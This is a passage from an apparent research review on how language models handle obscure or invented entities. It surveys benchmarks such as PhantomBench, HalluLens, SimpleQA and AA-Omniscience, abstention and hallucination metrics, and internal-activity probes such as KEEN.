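Researchers can rarely check that a real entity, such as an obscure footballer, is missing from a model's training text, so it is hard to use real entities to test how the model treats ones it wasn't trained on. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as its reason for testing models on made-up cities, countries, drugs and diseases.

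Researchers also don't need an answer key when they test invented names. If a footballer never existed, any birthplace the model gives is wrong, so the researcher only has to record whether it gave one. This makes it practical to test thousands of names.

A name can refer to nothing and still be familiar. Gotham City doesn't exist, but it appears often in models' training data. For this reason, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates fictional places from films, books and games from newly made-up ones. Tests with invented names work only if the names are new to the model, which researchers can make likely but rarely guarantee. For example, some of the names that Srinivas and colleagues used as invented ones appeared in The Pile.

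A model can also guess a correct answer from a name. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, asked 36 models what they knew about thousands of people, tools and papers, and told them to reply "unknown" if they did not recognize the name. A model got credit only for a correct, specific fact that it could not have taken from the question. Models earned credit in at most 2% of cases for invented people and tools, but in 6% for invented papers, because the papers' descriptive titles allowed plausible guesses. These rates don't measure how often the models made things up, since a fabricated biography earned no credit.

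### How PhantomBench makes its names

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) recombined parts of real names to make 62,411 invented ones. Of these, 36,901 are medical, scientific or legal terms. The other 25,510 are entities, mostly events such as festivals, conferences, elections and battles, with some creative works and places. To avoid privacy problems, they left out names they expected to belong to people, so the results may not apply to footballers.

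Each made-up term was a real one with half its words replaced. Some of the replacements were blends. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" were combined into "entermolecule", which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". Each made-up entity name joined a phrase that recurs in many names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer and more specific one, such as "Wagner".

They then searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. They tried four capitalization patterns and discarded any name with an exact match.

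An exact search can miss something real that goes by a slightly different name. One supposedly nonexistent disaster is "Ava Tropical depression", but a tropical cyclone called Ava hit Madagascar in 2018. Some terms also have an obvious meaning. Levamisole is a real drug, so "levamisole dermatitis" would naturally mean skin inflammation caused by it, but a model that gave this definition without a caveat would count as fabricating. The reported fabrication rates therefore include some reasonable answers, though Jung and Gonen don't estimate how many.

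### Asking whether something exists and asking what it means

Jung and Gonen asked four basic kinds of question about each name: whether the thing exists ("Is 'X' a real term?"), what it means, when it appeared or happened, and where. The last three presuppose that it exists. Jung and Gonen used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each reply as an abstention or a fabrication. Abstaining included expressing doubt, asking for context, suggesting that the user meant something else, and offering a guess presented as a guess. Every other reply counted as a fabrication.

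They tested 21 models, but only six on the full set, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters. On average, these six fabricated in 16.2% of cases when asked whether the thing exists and in 33.4% when asked what it means. Without Gemma 3 12B, which raises both considerably, the averages are about 10% and 23%, so asking for the meaning still more than doubles the rate.

The table gives the share of fabricated replies for ten models on a smaller sample of 1,060 terms and 1,200 entities.

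| Model | Terms: does it exist? | Terms: what does it mean? | Entities: does it exist? | Entities: what is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6% | 11% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 28% | 7% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
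| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 15% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% | 22% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the clearest contrast, with its rate on terms rising from 2.83% to 35.00%. The terms were the same, so the model must have defined at least 32% of them without adequate caveats even though it denied or doubted their existence in a separate reply. It seems to have a usable signal that a term may not exist but often fail to act on it.

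The evidence for that reading is incomplete. The question "Is 'X' a real term?" suggests that X might not be real, and a model that answered no to every such question would produce the same gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed no gap on entities, fabricating in 29% of cases with either question.

Presupposing that something exists can't be the whole explanation either. Questions about dates presuppose existence just as questions about meaning do, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro invented dates for only 2.26% of the terms. On the full set, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers in 10% of cases when asked about existence but in only 1.4% when asked for a date. Jung and Gonen suggest that asking for a date or place restricts what the model can say, while asking for a meaning leaves room for many plausible answers. Their other open-ended questions, about a term's origin, uses and related concepts, also drew more fabrications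 than questions about dates and places.

A question that presupposes something exists is also weak evidence that it does, because people who ask when a festival took place are usually asking about a real one. This could justify a model replying "I don't know of that festival" instead of "There is no such festival", but not inventing a year.

The answer format can have an even larger effect. *PhantomFill* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.5 had to describe the reaction to an online post that had no visible replies. It declined in 98% of trials when it could answer in prose, but made up a reaction in all 40 trials when it had to fill in a "sentiment" field. The test did not involve unfamiliar names, but it shows that whether a newer model fabricates a claim can also depend on the answer format.

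In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test several equivalent wordings of a question before classifying an error. They found that about ten wordings were enough for stable results. If a model never answers correctly but expresses uncertainty under at least one wording, they classify the case as expressed uncertainty, not a hallucination. By this standard, some of the fabrications in PhantomBench might not count as hallucinations. Asking whether a term exists would not settle this, because that question is not equivalent to asking what the term means.

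### Size, reasoning and specialist training

Fabrication rates among the six core models, averaged over the four kinds of question, ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. These models are similar in size, so size can't explain the spread. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Gemma 2 9B, a generation older than Gemma 3 12B, averaged about 17%.

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models did better up to a point. When asked where invented entities were located or took place, the model with 1.7 billion parameters fabricated answers in 33% of cases, the 14-billion model in 16%, and the 32-billion model in 43%. In the Llama family, the rate on the same questions rose from 4% with 8 billion parameters to 36% with 70 billion. However, the larger Llama model was slightly better at saying whether terms exist.

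The reasoning models showed some of the widest gaps. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted only 4% of invented terms as real at its low reasoning setting, but in 73% of cases it described where they came from or were used. Jung and Gonen note that AbstentionBench, a test with many kinds of unanswerable question, also found that reasoning training made models abstain less. But they did not compare their reasoning models with otherwise identical models that lacked this training.

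At the medium setting, GPT-OSS 20B's rate on those questions about terms fell to 44%, but this rate covers only the 25% of replies that the model finished within the length limit. Those may have been the questions on which it abstained most readily, so the drop may not mean that more reasoning helps.

Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, made up meanings, dates and other details for invented medical terms about half as often as the general model Gemma 3 4B (47% versus 90%). But BioMistral made up details more often than the general Mistral model (76% versus 67%), and so did SaulLM, a legal model, on legal terms (90% versus 64%).

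Abstaining didn't always prevent errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found false information about related things in 11 of them. For example, when asked about a "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B wrote that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name, then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that Jung and Gonen marked as fabricated.

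### Fantasy names, mixed species and imaginary bookstores

Two earlier benchmarks made names in other ways. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, built UnknownBench partly with an online fantasy name generator. They put invented animals, foods, sports, countries, medicines and other nouns into question templates, with real ones in the same templates as a control. One pair of questions asks for the capital of Eprurg and the capital of France. In another part, they replaced a noun in real users' questions, so that "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" became a question about "my Wazzasoft". A third part used false claims about real things, such as colorless blood.

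Across all three parts, GPT-4 declined 65.1% of the unanswerable questions and 12.1% of the answerable ones. The published totals combine invented names with false claims, so they don't separately measure responses to unfamiliar names. The researchers detected refusals by searching for keywords, a method they report closely matched human judgment.

The paired templates are the strength of this design, because the wording of the question can't reveal which name is invented. But a model could still decline to answer about "Eprurg" or "Sruseoc" just because the spelling looks odd. Other invented names suggest an answer. When asked for the ingredients of "Iron Soy Jelly", Claude 2 listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder.

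Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made more natural-looking names for *HalluLens*. They swapped words between real names to produce 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as the animal *Penapis lusitanica*, and checked each against the database that supplied the parts. For another 1,950 names, they had language models invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and discarded any that turned up in a web search. How well a model spots invented names can depend on which model invented them, so two models proposed the names and a third combined them, with the roles rotating.

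All 13 models fabricated more about the mixed names than about the businesses, events and products. GPT-4o did so in 66% of cases for the mixed names and 19% for the others. Its rate among the mixed names ranged from 22% for medicines to 91% for bacteria. This may be partly because a species name carries information. One Claude model said that the invented plant *Koponeniella brandegeei* belongs to the genus *Koponeniella*, which follows from the name, but it also made up the claim that the plant is native to Mexico.

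The models fabricated most about invented businesses and events in moderately well-known places, and less about those in very well-known or little-known ones. Bang and colleagues measured how well known a place is by how often books mention it. They suggest that models have enough information about famous places to reject a false name, and can recognize when they have little information about obscure ones, but they did not test this explanation directly.

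Münch and colleagues got much lower rates with invented bacteria, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from improvements in the models. They tested some newer models, but their prompt also offered "NA" as a reply, while Bang and colleagues used open requests such as "I want to know more about".

### Selectivity

A test with invented names needs a comparison with real ones to measure selectivity, which is how much more often a model abstains on entities it doesn't know than on entities it knows.

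HalluLens shows that a score on invented names can mislead without a comparison to real ones. Both Gemma 2 models had a 0% fabrication rate on invented medicines because they refused to discuss any medicine, real or invented.

A simple measure of selectivity is the difference between the two abstention rates. It translates directly into the AUROC used earlier, with abstention as the signal:

AUROC = (1 + abstention rate on unknown entities − abstention rate on known entities) ÷ 2

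GPT-4's rates on UnknownBench give (1 + 0.651 − 0.121) ÷ 2, or about 0.77. The base version of Llama 2 7B declined 7.4% of the unanswerable questions and 7.1% of the answerable ones, which gives 0.50, the score expected by chance. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) later used UnknownBench to check whether fine-tuning improves this behavior.

Bang and colleagues also asked their 13 models 5,000 questions based on real Wikipedia pages. The table compares how often seven of the models abstained on the two kinds of test.

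| Model | Invented names | Real Wikipedia questions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 20% | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 6 |

Llama 3.1 8B had the second-best score on invented names, but it declined real questions almost as often. GPT-4o had a mediocre score on invented names, but one of the two largest gaps between its abstention rates on invented names and real questions. Across all 13 models, the two rates correlated at about 0.70, so a good score on invented names partly reflects a general tendency to decline.

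The comparison is somewhat unfair to cautious models. Bang and colleagues count every refusal to answer a Wikipedia question as a false refusal, because they assume that models trained on Wikipedia should know the answers. But when Llama 3.1 8B tried to answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, so many of its refusals probably prevented errors. The two tests also differ in form, since the Wikipedia questions ask for a specific fact and the others ask for a description.

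Jung and Gonen made a closer comparison in PhantomBench by asking the same kinds of question about common real concepts. Most models abstained much more on the invented ones, so they were selective to some degree. But the three that abstained most on invented names (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on real ones. This may explain part of the odd relationship between size and fabrication, since a small model that declines readily will score better than a large one that usually answers.

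### Whether invented names can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen propose using invented names as a proxy for rare real ones, which are harder to test because someone has to establish the right answers. To test the proxy, they selected about 2,200 rare concepts with no more than 15 matches in the Dolma corpus and about 2,000 common ones with at least 500. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question, and two kinds of concept (terms and entities). Rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with rates on rare concepts and at 0.322 with rates on common ones.

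The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty or suggesting an alternative. On common concepts, they more often assumed the concept existed and said that the question didn't apply to it, for example when asked for the date of something that has no date.

But two rates can be correlated without being equal, so one may be a poor estimate of the other. The correlation would be 1 even if every model abstained exactly half as often on rare concepts as on invented ones. The 64 settings also aren't independent, because each model contributes eight of them. A model that abstains readily in general will push up the correlation whether or not it recognizes rare names. This tendency should also raise the correlation with common concepts, so it probably doesn't explain all of the difference between 0.755 and 0.322.

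Abstaining from a question about a rare entity could also withhold useful information, which isn't a risk with an invented one. A model may have learned something about a festival that its training text mentions 15 times, so it could answer correctly. Jung and Gonen compared how often the models abstained, but not how often their answers about rare concepts were right. Dolma also matches the training text exactly only for OLMo-7B, one of the eight models. For the others, a concept that is rare in Dolma may be more common in the text they learned from.

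The invented entities may also be easier to spot than rare real ones because their names sound more generic. Two English speakers rated samples of names for specificity on a scale of 1 to 5. Invented entities averaged 2.64 and rare real ones 3.62, a statistically significant difference. A model might ask for context because a name sounds generic, without recognizing that it is unfamiliar. Plausibility ratings did not differ significantly, but the comparison included only 12 rare entities and 10 rare terms, too few to rule out a difference.

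GPT-4o's results in HalluLens are another reason to interpret these tests cautiously. It abstained on 58% of questions about invented names but on only 4% of Wikipedia questions, and it answered 45% of the remaining Wikipedia questions incorrectly. It rarely declined even questions about the least prominent pages. Evidently, it didn't abstain on most of the real facts it didn't know. Many of those questions may concern subjects that GPT-4o recognized but knew too little about, a situation that invented names can't reproduce.

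A more direct test compares a model's responses to famous, rare and invented names of the same kind. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) does this for a family of Polish models, with 42 names of each sort for athletes, cities, writers and musicians. The invented names follow Polish word patterns and are roughly as long as the famous ones. Researchers can then see whether a model treats rare names like invented ones or as a case between famous and invented.

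## How released models handle hard factual questions

Several benchmarks directly test how models treat real facts that they failed to learn, which tests with invented names can't show. They ask hard factual questions, usually with web search turned off, and record whether the model answers correctly, answers wrongly or declines. Testers run these benchmarks on new commercial models within days of release, so the results cover models that few academic studies have examined.

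### SimpleQA and its three grades

Wei, Karina and colleagues (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time, such as a name or a date. The question writers looked at four answers from OpenAI models to each question and had to replace the question if none of them was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two people agreed on the answer.

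SimpleQA grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined 35.0%. GPT-4o had the higher overall accuracy, but Claude was right slightly more often when it answered (44% against 39%).

The researchers also asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence in it. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but accuracy was well below the stated figure at nearly every level. In a second test, they asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. For OpenAI's o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched accuracy, so it was a better indicator of accuracy than the model's stated confidence.

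Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and dealt with questions whose sources disagreed. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55.6 on a measure that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted. Two months later, Google reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

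### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

A high score on SimpleQA Verified doesn't show what a model does with questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. But on 88% of the questions it did not get right, the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm also reported that, when the benchmark launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one.

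The firm calls the 88% figure a hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it got wrong or declined, which is 20 ÷ 40, or 50%. A model that gets 40 right, gets 5 wrong and declines 55 has a rate of 5 ÷ 60, or 8%. The name is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are wrong, which for the first model is 20 of 80, or 25%.

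AA-Omniscience also has a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The first model, which guesses more, scores 40, and the second scores 35. This is the threshold rule of Kalai and colleagues with t set to 0.5, so a guess raises the score on average if it has a better than even chance of being right.

The original benchmark had 6,000 questions in six areas: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent wrote them from academic and industry sources (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*). In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced this set with version 1.1. It dropped public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected questions that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Each model answers the new version's 3,000 questions once,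 in its own words and without tools.

There is little sign that developers inflated their scores by training on the public questions. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### The figures for autumn 2026

The table shows results for three models on version 1.1, from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm published the hallucination rates, the net scores and the accuracy of the two Gemini models. The remaining numbers are approximate and were calculated from the published ones.

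| Model and reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a rate of 50% in October. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a rate of 59% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra got two thirds of the questions right, its 59% rate would mean about 20 wrong answers per 100 questions.

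These numbers are good evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon can tell, to a useful degree, which questions it can answer. It was right on about 93% of the questions it attempted. If it had declined questions at random, answering all of them should have given it about 93% accuracy on the whole set. But the highest accuracy of any model on version 1.1 around the start of November was 68%, by Claude Fable 5.1.

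We can roughly estimate how well Carbon separates questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose it could have answered 68% correctly if it had never declined. Then it declined 10 of the 68 questions it could answer, or 15%, and about 27 of the 32 it couldn't, or 86%. The formula from the previous section gives an AUROC of about 0.85. The 68% is only a guess at what Carbon knows, and a lower figure would make the separation look better.

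Carbon may be better at this than Claude Opus 5.5, or it may only be more cautious. Per 100 questions, Claude attempted about 20 more than Carbon, and got 7 more right and 13 more wrong. If Carbon had lowered its threshold for answering and attempted another 20 questions with that mix of results, the two models would look nearly the same. A tester could settle this only by running each model at several thresholds or ranking its answers by confidence.

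A low hallucination rate by itself shows very little, since a model can get 0% by declining every question. Before the October revision, the lowest rate (1%) belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters and is unlikely to be the best at judging its own knowledge. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher hallucination rate than Gemini 4 Argon but also a higher net score, because it answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly.

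The rates can change a lot between one model and its successor. OpenAI's fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older question set, while accuracy rose by 4 points, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. Declining questions indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy, so GPT-6 Astra either became more selective about which questions it declined or gained enough knowledge to offset the correct answers it withheld. Google's rate fell further on the same set, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 15% for Gemini 4 Argon, but Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model in between, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Neither company has disclosed enough about its training for outsiders to say what caused these changes.

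The choice of questions also affects the rates. When Artificial Analysis revised the set, Argon's rate dropped from 15% to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly moved (51% to 50%). This may be because some of the old questions had faulty answer keys. A model that answers only when it is fairly sure makes few real errors, so faulty keys could account for a large part of its apparent errors, but they would make little difference to the rate of a model that guesses often.

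### Four kinds of question a model should struggle with

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that models should mostly be unable to answer, with 750 of each of four kinds:

- **Invented entities:** people, organizations, places, scientific concepts and works that don't exist.
- **Recent events:** things that happened after the models' training data ended.
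- **Very obscure facts:** real but rarely mentioned facts about culture, geography, history, science and sport.
- **Missing details:** questions about a short document from which the researchers removed the answer.

They ran the test in August 2026 with search turned off and discarded any reply for which the provider reported hidden reasoning, which excluded some of the newest models. A program sorted the remaining replies into abstentions, hedged answers, unhedged right answers, and unhedged wrong answers. The table groups abstentions and hedged answers as "held back". The calibration error covers only unhedged answers.

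| Model | Held back | Right, unhedged | Wrong, unhedged | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 10% | 16% | 14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% | 42 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 82% | 5% | 13% | 40 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86% | 3% | 11% | 52 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 10% | 32% | 55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 9% | 49% | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 4% | 39% | 74 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 13% | 50% | 42 |
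| Nova Pro | 44% | 7% | 49% | 58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36% | 8% | 56% | 46 |
| Nova Micro | 44% | 3% | 53% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 9% | 63% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 9% | 54% | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 7% | 65% | 70 |

The table ranks the models by the study's overall score, which weights avoiding unhedged errors at 45%, holding back at 30% and calibration at 25%. The four Claude models rank in the top four. Claude 3 Haiku is one of the oldest models in the group, so holding back doesn't require a recent or very capable model.

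The gaps between models are probably smaller than they look. Two people checked 560 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them, and their checks showed that the program had missed many cases of holding back, underestimating the rate by about 14 points on average. Because it made this mistake less often with the Claude models, it exaggerated their lead. With labels based on the human coding, the top four models were the same, but in a different order.

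The obscure facts are the closest match to the subject here. Models answered 23.6% of them correctly without hedging, so they knew many of these facts. Across the 14 models, scores on obscure facts correlated with scores on invented entities at 0.91. This fits Jung and Gonen's proposal that invented names can stand in for rare ones, but a general readiness to decline would produce the same pattern. Şenol and colleagues had no matching set of well-known facts or real entities, so it is unclear whether a model that declined the obscure questions would also have declined easy ones.

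The study's prompt also told models to report a confidence of 0 if they gave no answer, but only 7% to 80% of abstentions came with a 0, depending on the model. When models ignored the instruction, most tended to write 1, while two of the Claude models often wrote figures such as 95% to 98%, perhaps to say how sure they were that they should decline. Pooling these numbers with ordinary confidence ratings would make those two models look badly overconfident on questions they had declined to answer.

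### Figures from the developers

AI companies also publish results from their own tests in system cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and risks at release. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) includes PersonQA, a set of questions about public facts concerning people. On this test, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, while o4-mini had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's higher hallucination rate to the smaller model's more limited knowledge of the world.

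These rates appear to be shares of all questions, whereas Artificial Analysis calculates errors as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. By that definition, the rate would be about 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini, which reverses their order. o4-mini made more errors because it had less knowledge, but it was no more likely to guess when it lacked the answer. PersonQA's published results also don't separate famous people from obscure ones.

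Developers' figures can be hard to interpret for other reasons. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's reported hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for GPT-6 Astra that month, so the two organizations use the term for different things.

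### Hard questions and obscure subjects

None of the benchmarks in this section reports results by entity popularity. AA-Omniscience breaks its scores down by subject area and, for software questions, by programming language. Its hallucination rate covers both questions about obscure subjects and questions about obscure details of famous ones. A model that only recognizes when a name is unfamiliar would still guess at obscure details of famous subjects.

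Question selection also affects the results. SimpleQA kept only questions that at least one OpenAI model had answered wrongly, which favors questions that tempt models to guess over those that models readily decline. This may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. AA-Omniscience calculates each model's hallucination rate only on the questions that model failed to answer correctly, so the rates of different models cover different questions. If a strong model misses a third of the questions and a weaker one misses half, the strong model's third may be more misleading. It would be fairer to compare two models on the questions that both missed.

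The earlier studies of Wikipedia facts don't fill this gap. Calderon and colleagues compared popular and rarely viewed pages, but they measured what GPT-5 and Gemini 3 know, not whether they decline to answer. HalluLens did compare refusals by the prominence of the page, but with older models such as GPT-4o. By adding page views for the subject of each question to its existing data, Artificial Analysis could probably determine whether Gemini 4 Carbon declines more often about obscure subjects, such as a reserve goalkeeper, than about famous ones, such as Pelé.

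### What changes with web search

Most people now use these models with web search, which makes them much more accurate. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that GPT-4o got 90% of SimpleQA right with search and 38% without. With search on, the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can find and read the right page. SimpleQA's writers had to support every answer with a web source, so the answers are all online, which isn't true of everything a user might ask about an obscure person.

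Recognizing an obscure entity is still useful when a model can search, because it helps determine when to search. Using PopQA, Mallen and colleagues showed in 2022 that adding retrieved text helped with unpopular entities but sometimes caused errors on popular ones the model already knew. They got better results by retrieving text only when an entity's page views fell below a threshold. A model that could reliably judge how well it knows an entity could make this choice without looking up page views.

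The model must also detect when the page it has found doesn't contain the answer. Şenol and colleagues tested a simple version of this by removing the relevant detail from documents. Models declined to answer in 96.6% of cases when the detail was missing, and answered correctly in 99.2% when the researchers restored it. They did both in 95.8% of cases, so they weren't simply declining every question.

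Models that handled missing details well weren't consistently better at spotting invented entities. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first of the 14 models on missing details but tenth on invented entities, while Claude 4 Sonnet ranked first on invented entities and eleventh on missing details. The correlation between the two scores was −0.14, though with so few models the true relationship could be moderately positive or negative. A company that chooses a model because it admits to not knowing obscure names therefore can't assume it will also admit when a search has failed.

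The missing-detail test was also easier than a real search because the documents were short and a visible redaction mark replaced the answer. A web page about an obscure footballer would just leave out his birthplace, or it might give the birthplace of another player with the same name.

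## Reading familiarity from internal activity before the model answers

Benchmarks record only what a model writes. Researchers can also record an open model's internal activity after it reads a question and before it starts to answer. If that activity differs between questions about Pelé and questions about a reserve goalkeeper, the model contains information about which one is obscure, even if its answers sound equally sure. Srinivas and colleagues found such a difference between real and invented names in base models. Other studies have looked for it in finished assistants and tested whether it reflects popularity, spelling or the ability to answer correctly.

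### From a name to a probe

At every layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token in its input. Each layer adds to the vector, including information from earlier tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, splits "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". A token receives information only from the tokens before it, so "oleon" is the first token whose vector can include information from the whole name. Most studies of entity names therefore read the vector at the name's last token.

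At the entity's name, the model first gathers what it has learned about the entity, and it later selects the requested fact. In between, according to research cited in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the middle layers carry this information from the name to the last token of the prompt. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that the kind of fact requested, such as a birthplace, begins to control the output at the last token earlier than the entity does, by 31% to 44% of the model's depth, even though information about the entity is available at the name from the earliest layers. Researchers can therefore look for familiarity at the end of the name or at the end of the prompt.

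For some famous entities, this early processing doesn't depend on the exact spelling. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for single neurons that respond consistently to one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most consistent neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 popular entities. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct spelling, and tests with an acronym and names in other languages gave similar results. The evidence was weaker in the six other models, and the study did not cover obscure entities.

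A probe turns a vector into a score. A simple kind compares the average vector for known names with the average for unknown names, then measures where a new vector falls along the line between them. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that the averages were (3, 1) for known names and (1, 2) for unknown ones. The direction from unknown to known is (2, −1), and the midpoint is (2, 1.5). A new name at (2.5, 1) is (0.5, −0.5) from the midpoint, so its score is:

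(0.5 × 2 + (−0.5) × (−1)) ÷ √5 = 0.67

The score is positive, so the name falls on the known side. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and many probes learn a separate weight for each one. This lets a probe fit accidental differences between two small groups of names, so researchers test it on names it wasn't trained on. Even then, a good result shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

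### Predicting accuracy from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built KEEN, a probe that predicts the share of questions about an entity that a model answers correctly. The model reads only "This document describes" and the entity's name, without any question. The probe's input is the vector at the name's last token, averaged over three neighboring layers about three quarters of the way through the model. For example, Pythia-12B answered 8 of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so the probe is trained to predict 0.67 for his name.

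The researchers used 3,472 entities from PopQA, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on entities it had not seen. In six models, its scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The signal is useful but rough, since a correlation of 0.64 accounts for only about 41% of the variation in accuracy. The scores tended to be too high for entities with low accuracy and too low for those with the highest accuracy. The scores of a probe trained on these questions also correlated, at about 0.6, with the share of correct statements in biographies the models wrote, so the probe had learned more than what makes one set of questions easy.

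Wikipedia page views did much worse, correlating at only 0.25 to 0.32 with accuracy on the questions. Part of the gap arises because a few pages have enormous numbers of views, and this type of correlation measures how well the points fit a straight line. For Vicuna-13B's biographies, the correlation with page views rose from 0.37 to 0.65 when Gottesman and Geva used a logarithmic scale with cut-offs, compared with 0.66 for KEEN. They report that KEEN still did better than this improved measure in the other cases.

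Converting the vectors into the tokens they make more likely also gives some idea of what the probe detects. In Gottesman and Geva's models, tokens such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" were associated with high scores, and numbers, abbreviations and word endings with low ones. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) found a similar contrast in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The vector for a prompt about Tesla pointed to alternating current, but invented names with the same number of tokens, such as Halvard Kessler, yielded only fragments of the name and junk. When a model has learned nothing about a name, the vector apparently contains little beyond the name itself.

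KEEN scores were lower for entities on which Vicuna-13B and Pythia-12B more often hedged or said "I don't know". Some of this correlation is expected, because a reply of "I don't know" contains no correct answer and so lowers the accuracy that the probe learns to predict.

Gottesman and Geva also checked whether the KEEN score changes when the model learns about an entity. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, for 20 entities, without retraining the probe. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 16 percentage points and the score by 0.18.

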